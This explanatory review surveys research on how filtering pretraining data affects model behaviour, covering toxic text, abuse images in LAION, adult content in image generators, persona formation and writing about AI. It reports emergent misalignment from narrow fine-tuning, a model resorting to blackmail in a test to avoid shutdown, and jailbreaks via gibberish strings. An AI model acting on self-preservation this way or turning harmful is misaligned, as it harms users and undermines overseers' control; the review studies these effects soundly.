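In both studies, a base model trained on more toxic text produces more of it and is better at detecting it. The studies disagree about filtering mainly because Longpre and colleagues judge a model's output straight after pretraining, while Li and colleagues judge it after correction. Longpre and colleagues' result matters more to someone who plans to use a base model as it is. Most people use models that have had post-training, so Li and colleagues' result would matter more to them if it holds for those models.

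The studies also cover different amounts of toxic text. Longpre and colleagues removed toxic text already present in web data. Li and colleagues added text from a single abusive forum, and even their smallest addition made up 5% of the corpus, far more than an ordinary corpus would include. Their comparison model also saw some toxic text, because C4 still contains harmful pages, about 2% by Mendu, Yenala and colleagues' count. Their experiment therefore compares a little toxic text with a lot. It doesn't show that an ordinary filter, which reduces a small share to a smaller one, makes later correction harder. Testing that would require giving filtered and unfiltered models the same post-training, which neither team did.

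### Does a model have to know bad text to avoid it?

No one seems to have independently replicated the 4chan experiment, and it has several weaknesses. One is that all the added text came from a single forum with a strong style. The models may partly have learned to recognise that style, and steering may have moved them away from it. The probes are some evidence against this, since the team tested them on ToxiGen, whose machine-written statements don't come from the forum.

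The difference in training size is a bigger problem. At a share of 10%, the models were trained on about 2 billion tokens of 4chan text. A training set of 15 trillion tokens would still contain 15 billion toxic tokens if a filter had cut their share to 0.1%. If a model needs a certain amount of toxic text to form a clear concept, large models probably get enough despite filtering, but they may not if it needs a certain share. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so the amount and share of toxic text rose together, and their results can't show which one matters.

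The toxicity scores are imperfect too. Longpre and colleagues used Perspective API both to filter the text and to judge the output. The API wrongly flags some neutral text, and a model that isn't trained on such text will presumably produce less of it. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from the model producing fewer harmless sentences that the API would flag. Li and colleagues also used the API to judge output, although their probes used human ratings.

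Other experiments give more support to filtering. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, trained models with up to one billion parameters on a billion tokens of web text, which each model read four times. When they filtered out toxic examples, they put clean text in their place, so the corpus stayed the same size. They used a different toxicity classifier, Detoxify, though again for both filtering and judging. For their largest Pythia model, the results were:

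| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation in 25 tries | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 18.7 |
| Word list | 44.8% | 18.5 |
| Toxicity filter | 35.7% | 18.6 |
| DPO on the unfiltered model | 43.3% | 19.1 |
| Penalty on toxic tokens | 6.5% | 22.2 |
| Penalty, then DPO | 4.8% | 22.6 |

With the amount of text held constant, the toxicity filter reduced toxic output more than DPO did and did not worsen perplexity. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a story passage fell slightly, from 50.9% to 49.1%.

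The team's own method, the penalty, first estimates how much each training token contributes to toxic output and selects the worst, up to 2% of the corpus. It then reverses the sign of the usual training loss on those tokens, from −log *p* to +log *p*, which pushes the model to avoid them. This worked far better than deletion but made the model noticeably less fluent. The penalty also helped against attacks. When the team tuned text to draw toxic continuations from a smaller model, the attacks succeeded 39–43% of the time against the ordinary and DPO versions and 22% against the penalised one.

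These results don't refute Li and colleagues, because Coalson and colleagues applied DPO to the unfiltered and penalised models but not to the filtered ones, so they didn't test whether filtering gets in the way of correction. The penalised model also learns from the toxic text. Pushing its activations towards toxicity changed nothing, but pushing them the opposite way made it produce toxic text for every prompt. It had apparently learned a direction that suppresses toxicity, which fits the idea that a model avoids toxic text better if it has some representation of it. On this evidence, though, a developer doesn't have to let the model learn to imitate abuse and then correct it.

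It is less clear whether ignorance makes correction harder for subjects other than toxicity. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes models trained on text without medical content and then taught to refuse medical questions. Models trained with only the medical tokens removed generalised the refusals at least as well as unfiltered ones, but a model trained with whole medical documents removed did poorly. The paper's explanation is that a token-filtered model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That wouldn't work for toxicity, because an abusive sentence consists mostly of words that the model has seen in harmless text.

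The context of bad text may matter as much as the amount. *Alignment Pretraining* found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's choices more than only removing discussion of badly behaved ones. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. Raw 4chan posts don't include that rejection, and in Li and colleagues' experiment it had to come from later correction. *Alignment Pretraining* still suggests that developers may need to filter out especially harmful examples of AI behaviour, in case later training doesn't cover them.

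## What does removing adult content achieve?

Developers remove sexual images and text for three reasons. Some of the material is illegal, especially sexual images of children. Developers may also want to stop a model from producing unrequested explicit output. And a company may prohibit adult content in its products, for example because it sells to schools. Removing illegal images is worthwhile even if it doesn't change the model. The other two reasons depend on whether the trained model behaves differently, and the best evidence on that comes from image generators, not language models.

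### Illegal images

Producing and distributing sexual images of children is illegal in the US and most other jurisdictions, as Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) notes. Every copy of these images in a training set also keeps them in circulation. Developers therefore have to remove them whether or not a model would learn anything from them.

The best-known case is LAION-5B, a public index of 5.8 billion web images and their captions. Stability AI used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight image generator. Fortune (2023) reported that, until late 2023, anti-abuse researchers thought image generators produced sexual images of children only by combining concepts learned from adult pornography and from innocent photos of children. Then Thiel (2023), of the Stanford Internet Observatory, showed in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML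 Training Data and Models* that the index included real images of child sexual abuse.

Thiel compared hashes, short fingerprints computed from images, with lists of known abuse images. He also searched for images similar to the matches and ran classifiers. The researchers did not view the abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that they found 3,226 suspected cases and that outside parties confirmed 1,008 of them. The confirmed cases make up about one image in 5.8 million.

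LAION (2024), the nonprofit behind the index, withdrew it and released a cleaned version eight months later. It checked the index against more than 16 million hashes from British and Canadian child protection organisations, plus Thiel's hashes, and removed 2,236 links. Many of these were probably dead already. LAION calls the figure an upper bound on links to material its partners knew about. The true total could be higher, because exact hashes miss altered copies and images that nobody has reported.

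Removing adult images in general offers some protection against unknown abuse images. LAION had already scored every image for how likely it was to be unsafe, and most of the known abuse images scored above 0.99. One of its two new versions leaves out all images scoring above 0.45, about 3% of the original index, to remove most adult content.

Large companies now scan their training data for child sexual abuse material. In 2025, Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of suspected images to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and removed them before training. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) also says that Google and OpenAI have reported suspected cases, while Anthropic searches for them but has reported none. Amazon deliberately set a loose matching threshold, so many of its reports were false alarms. It also gave so little information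 about the images' origin that the center couldn't act on the reports.

In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn calculates that at least 78% of the reports with the "Generative AI" box ticked in early 2025 involved no AI-generated abuse images. Those reports came from Amazon's scans of its training data. Because NCMEC's form had only a single "Generative AI" box, many people took Amazon's figures as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images.

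In the EU, how a developer trains a model can now affect whether the developer may sell it. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act bans systems that generate sexual images of children, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* says the ban covers systems whose design or training makes such output foreseeable and reproducible, as well as systems without adequate safeguards. Filtering the training images may help a developer comply, but a model trained on filtered images may still be able to produce banned ones.

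### How much does filtering reduce unsafe output?

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of cause and effect in *No Safe Dose*. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on datasets that differed only in size and share of unsafe images. They started with 7.94 million captioned images, all AI-generated, of which the automatic classifier LlavaGuard judged 1.2% unsafe. They removed these unsafe images for one model and duplicated them for others to raise the share to 5% and 9.6%.

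"Unsafe" covers nine categories, including violence and weapons. Nudity and sexual content together make up 42% of the unsafe images. Each model then produced 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from adversarial prompts, which ask for something unsafe. The last column adds the team's separate figures for nudity and sexual content:

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output, all prompts | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts | Nudity or sexual content, all prompts |
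|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 5.1% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 8.8% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 9.0% |

Removing every flagged image from the original collection cut unsafe output by about a fifth and sexual output by about a third. Sexual content and nudity accounted for roughly two thirds of the overall reduction. Pictures of weapons were the largest unsafe category but contributed much less. However, the team removed all nine categories together, so the experiment doesn't show what removing only adult images would do.

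The first unsafe images matter most. Friedrich and colleagues fitted a curve to their results, in which *p* is the unsafe share in percent:

unsafe output = 16.6 + 10.6 × *p*^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + *p*^1.16).

By this formula, halving the unsafe share from 9.6% to 4.8% lowers unsafe output by about 1 percentage point, while halving the share from 1.2% to 0.6% lowers output by 2. A developer whose collection has a high share of unsafe images would gain little from a filter that misses half of them.

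Individual results varied considerably by chance. The team trained five models on data with no unsafe images and five on data with 1.2% unsafe images, then generated five sets of images from each model. Unsafe output averaged 17.7% for the clean models and 21.8% for the others, but single results for the clean models ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%. The average difference of about four percentage points is therefore much more reliable than any one comparison. The absolute rates differed under three other classifiers, but the clean model was still the safest.

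Ordinary users would notice little difference. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, about 1% of images were unsafe regardless of the training data. That is only about ten images per model, so the test could have missed a small effect. In this experiment, filtering mainly protected against people trying to get unsafe images.

The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When the team put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a collection of one million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the model with the smaller collection also saw each unsafe image about eight times as often. To test whether this repetition explained the rise, the team trained a model for twice as long on a collection in which 0.6% of images were unsafe. Unsafe output barely changed, from 18.4% to 18.8%, which suggests that the share matters more than the repetition.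 Planted backdoors in language models seem to work differently, since Souly and colleagues found that their success depends on the number of poisoned documents.

### How a model composes unsafe images from safe ones

Even the model trained with no flagged images produced unsafe output in 16.6% of cases. The filter may have missed some unsafe images, so Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that all four classifiers labeled safe. This removed another 14.7% of the collection, but unsafe output fell only to 13.6%. When they instead used 1.5 million real web photographs, filtered with LlavaGuard, unsafe output rose to 23.1%, so the source of the images made more difference here than removing the unsafe ones.

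The most likely explanation is that the model combines things it has learned separately. An image generator learns what objects, bodies, materials and poses look like, and how they relate to words. A model that has seen kitchen knives, frightened faces and red paint may be able to draw a stabbing without having seen one. Similarly, a model learns a good deal about bodies from beach photos and classical statues, even without pornography in its training data.

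Part of the model's knowledge also comes from outside its training images. A text encoder, a separate model trained earlier, turns the prompt into numbers that guide the picture. The team tried two other encoders. CLIP is a widely used model trained on images and captions, and SafeCLIP is a version retrained to suppress unsafe concepts. They also tested a larger generator and trained the standard one further on safe images:

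| Version of the generator | Unsafe output, no unsafe training images | Unsafe output, 1.2% unsafe training images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| Three times as many parameters | 16.3% | 19.7% |
| CLIP encoder | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP encoder | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Standard, after fine-tuning on safe images | 25.3% | 26.6% |

Filtering helped by a similar amount with every encoder, and SafeCLIP reduced unsafe output by about another five points compared with CLIP. Size made almost no difference. However, the encoder doesn't fully explain the unsafe output. The generator produced just as many unsafe images after the direction separating unsafe prompts from safe ones was removed from the standard encoder's output.

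The most worrying effect came from fine-tuning on about 3,000 attractive images that all four classifiers judged safe. It shrank the gap between the filtered model and the one trained on the original collection from 4.0 points to 1.3. The full fine-tuning was extreme, with about 1,600 passes over the images, but a run one twentieth as long also raised the filtered model's unsafe output by 8.7 points. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the model better at drawing realistic pictures of every kind, including unsafe ones.

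Unsafe results also depend on chance. The team gave the clean model 256 prompts, 16 times each. It never produced an unsafe image for 57% of the prompts, and always did for 2%. For the rest, it produced one on only some tries, so a persistent user would succeed much more often than the rates for single images suggest.

Models can combine concepts from their training data, so a developer might try to prevent a harmful combination by removing one of the concepts. In a case study published by the Partnership on AI (2024), the child safety nonprofit Thorn cites the mixture of explicit adult images and innocent images of children as one reason Stable Diffusion 1.5 is especially risky. Removing either the adult images or the images of children would break up that combination.

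In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Redmiles and Troncoso (2025) tested removing images of children from training data. Because generating child sexual abuse material would be illegal even for testing, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. When the filter missed even a small percentage of the images of children, users needed only a few more attempts to generate the stand-in. Fine-tuning could restore the concept even after perfect filtering. They conclude that current filters of this kind offer limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight models, and also make models worse at generating images of children for legitimate purposes.

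### What happens when people can retrain the model?

A company can enforce its product policy after training more easily if it controls access to the model. It can block prompts, check generated images and change its rules later. Users of an open-weight model can switch off these checks, so the training data matters more.

Stable Diffusion gives some evidence from actual use. Stability AI trained its 1.x models on loosely filtered images, then removed adult content before training version 2. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, searched Civitai, a site where people share images and modified models. Three searches for adult images returned more than 179,000 results for the 1.x models and 128 for version 2. They returned more than 300,000 for the later SDXL, but Stability AI didn't say whether it had filtered adult images from that model's training data.

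The raw counts probably exaggerate the effect, because fewer people used version 2 for any purpose. Models modified from 1.x included 49 adult ones for every 100 others, compared with 20 for version 2 and 69 for SDXL. This comparison partly accounts for popularity and still suggests that filtering had an effect. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that other changes to the models may have contributed. Users can teach a filtered model to produce adult images, but many apparently preferred a different model.

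Filtering doesn't always discourage people from using a model to make adult content. Alibaba says in one sentence of its report on the video generator Wan 2.1 that it filtered inappropriate content from all its training data, yet the Wan models are among the most popular for adult videos. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the filter missed too much or users added the ability later. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular open-weight video generators and found filtering of adult content reported for only two, with hardly any detail.

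### The side effects of OpenAI's filter

Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality from filtering. The model trained on the filtered collection scored 28.1 on a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones, and the model trained on the original collection scored 27.9 (lower is better). But such averages can miss a change in who appears in the pictures.

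OpenAI found such a change in 2022, when it filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. For each category, staff wrote a definition and collected a few hundred positive and negative examples to train a classifier. People then labeled images it had flagged, which reduced false alarms, and images similar to ones it had missed, which helped it catch more unsafe images. OpenAI set a strict threshold because it's easier to teach a model something later than to remove what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of those removed didn't break the company's rules.

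OpenAI compared two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one trained on filtered images and one on unfiltered images. The filtered version produced less explicit content but also fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, and the filtered version drew almost only men. Filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original images showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers used for filtering might also be biased.

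To correct this, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. Another classifier estimated the probability *P* that an image came from the unfiltered collection and not the filtered one. The image's weight was then

*P* / (1 − *P*).

An image with *P* = 0.8 would therefore count four times as much as one with *P* = 0.5. The classifier was deliberately simple so that it would recognise the broad kinds of image that had become rarer, but not learn the filter's exact rules. With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values. Further training with the weights brought the filtered model's pictures much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had shown bias.

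Weighting the remaining images can't restore a kind of picture that the filter has removed completely. OpenAI later made its filters less strict for DALL·E 3, which provided more training images and reduced the bias against women. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company also relied on safeguards outside the image model, such as refusals by ChatGPT.

### What is known about sexual text?

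There is much less evidence for language models. Several developers, including Reflection and the teams behind ELMOD and MixtureVitae, say they remove sexual text. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) reports that the creators of Dolma, an open corpus, used classifiers trained to detect hate and "NSFW" text. These reports don't describe how the filtering changed the models.

Experiments on filtering toxic text come closest to measuring the effect of removing adult content, but they mix sexual text with other kinds of toxic text. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), Ngo, Raterink and colleagues wrote harmful phrases and used a language model to estimate how likely each phrase was to follow a given document. They then removed the documents that made the phrases likely. Models trained on the rest were less likely to produce harmful text but did slightly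 worse on standard tests of language modelling.

Longpre and colleagues' tests, including their test of C4's word list, didn't count explicit output separately from insults and threats. None of these experiments isolates the effect of sexual text on a model's behavior. In 2024, *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* described studies of filters for toxic and explicit text as limited.

The results for images may not carry over to text. A picture of a naked body requires visual detail that harmless photos mostly lack, while an explicit story consists largely of ordinary words. A language model may therefore be even better than an image model at composing sexual content from harmless material. But it might produce such content unprompted less often if it had rarely seen any, though both of these guesses still need testing.

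The possible losses are also mostly unmeasured. Pornography can share much of its vocabulary with advice on contraception or a survivor's account of abuse. A filter that can't tell them apart could leave a model less able to answer questions about sexual health or recognise when someone is describing abuse. Slang and innuendo would be especially hard to filter. *DataComp* (2023), a paper on an image collection, found that its caption filter struggled with innuendo, acronyms and text in several languages. Such a filter could remove clinical pages and still leave suggestive ones.

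Content moderation needs models that can recognise what they should block. Longpre and colleagues' filtered models were worse at recognising toxic text. Filtering could also make models worse at recognising sexual harassment or grooming, but their tests didn't cover either. A developer could keep explicit text out of a public chatbot's training data and train a separate moderation model on it, though that would still require careful screening. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* reports that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found more than 120 images of known abuse victims in NudeNet, a collection that researchers use to train nudity detectors.

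An experimenter could measure the benefits and losses by training three language models: one on ordinary web text, one on web text without pornography, and one on web text without any sexual content, including medical and support pages. Each corpus would need the same number of tokens, and each model the same post-training. The tests should cover explicit output in response to harmless and adversarial prompts, answers about sexual health, replies to people who disclose abuse, and recognition of harassment. If the model trained without pornography produced less explicit text than the unfiltered model and did as well on the other tests, developers would have good reason to remove pornography but keep the medical and support pages.

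## How do fiction, forum posts and writing about AI shape behaviour?

Deleting a kind of text removes examples of how people behave, as well as facts and vocabulary. A novel can show how a murderer thinks, and a forum thread shows how strangers treat someone who asks a basic question. Some researchers think an assistant's behaviour depends heavily on which characters the model learned to imitate during pretraining.

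### The persona hypothesis

A persona is a consistent set of traits and values that a model can adopt when it writes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as whatever stays the same across one speaker's documents. Working out a speaker's persona makes the text easier to predict. For example, a forum argument is likely to continue differently depending on whether the last person to post is patient, sarcastic or lying.

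In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, a helpful character they call the Assistant. The three work at the AI company Anthropic and credit the idea to several earlier writers.

They suggest asking what sort of character would give the reply in each training example. In the strictest version of the hypothesis, training on a request *x* and a reply *y* works like updating on evidence:

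*P*(character | *x*, *y*) ∝ *P*(*y* | *x*, character) × *P*(character).

The last term comes from pretraining. Suppose 1% of the plausible characters are malicious, and malicious programmers leave a security hole in half of their programs, while other programmers do so in 5%. Seeing one insecure program then raises the probability that the programmer is malicious from 1% to about 9%, and seeing a second raises it to about 50%. Marks and colleagues think this strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence, but it shows how a few narrow examples could change a model's general behaviour.

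Experimenters have seen such changes. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave harmfully in unrelated situations. For example, models trained to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm people. The same code did not have this effect when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The hypothesis can explain both results, because a request for insecure code gives an honest programmer a reason to write it.

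On this view, the corpus determines which characters a model can imitate and how readily. Fiction contains heroes and villains, including many machines that turn on their makers. Forums contain people who answer questions, some generously and some with contempt. Most tutorials sound like a patient expert, so adding more of them should make a helpful persona easier to bring out. Marks and colleagues don't discuss tutorials, but they cite a finding that models represent the Assistant much as they represent helpful professionals.

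### What would count against it

Marks and colleagues accept that behaviour unlike that of any human or fictional character would be evidence against the hypothesis. Models have shown such behaviour by claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, contradicting themselves about whether 3 + 5 = 8, and complying with harmful requests after reading a string of gibberish. Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to a model imitating the Assistant badly, much as an author can write a character badly. That may be right, but this explanation makes the hypothesis hard to refute by observing behaviour alone.

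Experiments on training data are a better test. We would have good reason to doubt the hypothesis if the traits appeared only in post-training, or if adding thousands of documents about a kind of character left the assistant unchanged.

Anthropic's *persona selection model* could be true but incomplete. Programs have learned to play chess and Go by trial and error, without human games to imitate, so a system can acquire goals without a persona. In its summary of the model, Anthropic says it is unsure whether post-training adds such goals and whether longer post-training will make assistants less like personas.

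One experiment suggests that an assistant's preferences can influence text outside its own replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin, with heads meaning a pleasant task and tails a harmful one. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its base model showed no such preference.

### Where the characters are

In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) measured storytelling in Dolma, a pretraining dataset of three trillion tokens. They scored about 13 million three-sentence passages on 12 features, such as conflict, sensory detail and how much a passage presents events through one character's eyes. People annotated 400 passages, a large model labelled 25,000, and small classifiers trained on the model's labels scored the rest.

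Creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections scored high on character perspective. Tutorials used concrete language but scored low on most other features. Reddit and Project Gutenberg's out-of-copyright books scored high on perspective and conflict, while Wikipedia scored low on both and high on references to particular times.

The team picked three quarters of the passages for their resemblance to stories, so the study doesn't show what share of a corpus is narrative. Even in this sample, most documents scored near the minimum for perspective, emotion and the other character-related features. An ordinary sample would presumably score even lower.

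In the filtered web text that Wettig and colleagues sorted, personal blogs contain about twelve times as many tokens as creative writing, although developers often add books from other sources. If this ratio is typical, most of the personas a model could learn are ordinary people describing their lives and opinions.

A developer can't reliably choose which kinds of characters appear in the training data by changing the share of a format such as fiction. Johnson and colleagues found that narrative scores varied about as much within creative writing as across the whole sample. Adding fiction would add more of every kind of character, including detectives and torturers.

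### When traits form

If post-training only selects among personas, the traits of those personas should already exist in the base model. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for four traits in 17 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, saved from early in pretraining to the end. The traits were evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), impoliteness and humour.

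For each trait, they described a character called Alex who either had the trait or had its opposite, and asked the model to continue stories about Alex. A second model discarded continuations that made no sense or didn't fit the description. The team then averaged the model's activations over the remaining text and subtracted one average from the other:

*v* = *h*₊ − *h*₋,

where *h*₊ is the average with the trait and *h*₋ the average without it. The result is called a persona vector. If adding it to the activations makes the model's writing more evil, the vector has captured something the model uses to produce evil text.

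Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The effect of the evil vector levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Vectors from early versions also worked on the finished assistant, although they pointed in a rather different direction from the final ones. A second model, Apertus 8B, showed a similar pattern. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports the related finding that probes could detect emotion as well in base models as in their instruction-tuned versions.

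These results support the first half of the hypothesis. They also suggest that a developer would have to filter from the start of training to prevent a trait from forming, since text added later could only change how the model uses a trait it already has. But a model that can write an evil character doesn't necessarily behave like one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that evil forms early because it is common online and simple to express, but this is a guess, since they didn't change the corpus to test it.

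### Linking one trait to another

The second half of the hypothesis is that bringing out one of a character's traits also brings out the others. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented characters. One, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends.

The team used a language model to help write 1,000 documents about each character, mixed them with ordinary web text and trained two existing models on the result. This alone didn't make the models discourage friendships. The team then trained them on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the harmless rubber-duck style, and the models began urging users to let their friendships fade. Across three characters and two models, the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. It never appeared in models that had the second round of training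 without the documents.

The effect was fairly specific. When the team taught one of the models a different trait instead, such as an interest in chemistry rather than the character's interest in quantum mechanics, the hidden trait appeared in at most 10% of answers. A prompt asking for the harmless trait, without further training, also brought out the hidden trait in about half of the answers.

The model could also link traits that never appeared in the same document. Some documents paired the duck style with discouraging friendships, and others described a second character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. After training on the duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers. A filter that judges each document separately would miss a link like this.

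This is strong evidence that documents can create such links, but weaker evidence about ordinary fiction. In its instructions for the documents, the team stated outright that the two traits went together and, for one character, that those without the first trait lacked the second. Novels rarely link traits so explicitly. The team also trained finished models on a small, concentrated set of text, and leaves open whether the same happens in a realistic pretraining mixture.

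### Tracing misaligned behaviour to web pages

If emergent misalignment brings out villains that the model has already learned, it should be possible to find web pages that resemble them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for such pages in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, using four open-weight assistants of 7 to 27 billion parameters.

They first trained copies of each assistant on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and other copies on good advice in the same fields. They then asked every copy eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another model grade the answers. The copies trained on harmful advice gave coherent but misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, while the others almost never did.

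Next, they looked for differences inside the models. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. For each feature *i*, the team calculated

Δ*ᵢ* = average activation in the misaligned copy − average activation in the aligned copy.

They picked 126 of the features that changed most, choosing those whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, such as manipulation, sarcasm or attempts to get round a model's restrictions. They then turned each one up in the well-behaved copies. About a fifth of the features produced misaligned answers. The strongest, in Google's Gemma 3 27B, did so 62% of the time, more often than the harmful advice had. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so the selected ones seem to control the behaviour.

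Finally, the team looked at what these features respond to on the web. They ranked one million pages from the Olmo 3 corpus, drawn equally from its 24 topics, by how strongly the pages activated each of 23 features. Some of the top pages featured villains, domination and coercive control, including first-person accounts of abuse. Others had no common subject but shared a mocking or cynical tone. Most came from blogs and opinion posts on political or moral questions, and from fan pages about fictional characters.

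Few adult pages activated the features, but those that did activated them strongly. Some contained dark roleplay or coercive submission, and others used the urgent language of adult advertising. A filter that removed all adult pages would remove some of the relevant text and much unrelated text, but leave the blogs and fan pages in place.

The ranking doesn't show that the models learned anything from these pages. A model that learned about villains from novels would also respond to a fan page about a villain. The developers of the four assistants haven't published their training data, so the team can't tell whether the models ever read these pages. The result also partly reflects the team's choice of features, since selecting those with descriptions such as manipulation and harmful content was bound to turn up pages of that kind. Proving that the models learned from the pages would require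 training models with and without them, which the team couldn't afford.

### Why the human-written pages didn't work

Vetter and colleagues did run a less demanding test, in which they trained the finished assistants on the pages they had found. For three of the features, they kept the 1,000 pages that scored highest for quality and misalignment, and had a model write a user prompt for each. In one version, the answer was the original page with only web clutter removed. In another, a language model wrote a new question and answer inspired by the page.

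The table gives the results for Gemma 3 27B, with its result for harmful medical advice for comparison:

| Training text | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 35.0% | 5.4% |
| Human-written pages that activate the feature | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Synthetic pairs based on those pages | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Synthetic pairs based on random pages | 4.0% | Similar to the row above |

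The human-written pages mostly made the model incoherent. The synthetic pairs produced more misalignment and far less incoherence. They also worked on Gemma 2 9B, which reached 10.8% misalignment on pairs made for Gemma 3, even though the pages had been chosen using a feature from a different model.

Content mattered, since the pairs based on villainous pages produced more than twice as much misalignment as those based on random ones. But content wasn't enough, because the original pages had the same subject matter and failed to produce misalignment. The form of the synthetic answers made the difference. They may have worked because they read as replies to a question, while a blog post placed after a prompt still reads as a blog post. Their wording may also have helped, since it came from a language model and may be easier for another model to learn from. The experiment changed both at once,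 so its results can't separate the two effects.

It also provides little evidence about whether such pages are dangerous in pretraining. A model trained on them as ordinary blog posts may learn how a cynical writer sounds without learning that an assistant should sound that way. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic pairs attach an existing persona to the assistant's role. If so, a villain in a novel does little harm until later training links that kind of character to the assistant.

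### Writing about AI

An assistant learns early in post-training that it is an AI, so stories about AI systems may be especially relevant to it. When experimenters began Claude Opus 4's reply with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Paperclip-making is a stock example in writing about AI disasters, and Marks and colleagues think post-training is extremely unlikely to have rewarded it.

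Anthropic has made a stronger claim about the same model, which had resorted to blackmail in a test to avoid being shut down. The company thinks the model most likely learned this from science fiction, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require training a comparable model without that text.

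*Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice, Radmard and colleagues, comes closest to such a test, though with much smaller models. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion in midtraining. The first was trained on ordinary text. For the second, they removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000, and repeated other documents to replace the lost text. The last two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one model's documents the systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

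The researchers measured behaviour by telling each model that it was an AI and giving it 4,174 invented situations, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. They based 2,671 of the situations on articles and similar sources about AI safety, and wrote the synthetic documents around these. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so these test whether the effect carries over to new situations.

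| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Documents on misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Documents on well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. Documents about misaligned AI had a small effect that didn't carry over. Removing text about AI helped the base model considerably, but most of the advantage disappeared after all four models had the same post-training. Combining this removal with the documents about well-behaved AI gave 16% after post-training, no better than using those documents alone.

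The third row of the table is the hardest to explain, because the model that had read extra documents about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to target later, as Li and colleagues argue for toxic text. However, the timing of exposure seems to matter as much as the exposure itself. When Tice and colleagues added such documents only in the last billion tokens before post-training, the rate of misaligned choices rose to 73% in the base model and was still 46% after post-training.

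These results don't confirm that science fiction is to blame. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and didn't distinguish between novels, news reports and research papers. The added documents also varied in format, from lecture transcripts to film plots.

### How much the two-option questions show

A model that guesses scores 50% on a question with two options, so the ordinary model's 45% is hard to interpret. If a model guesses on a share *g* of the questions and picks the misaligned option with probability *m* on the rest, its score is

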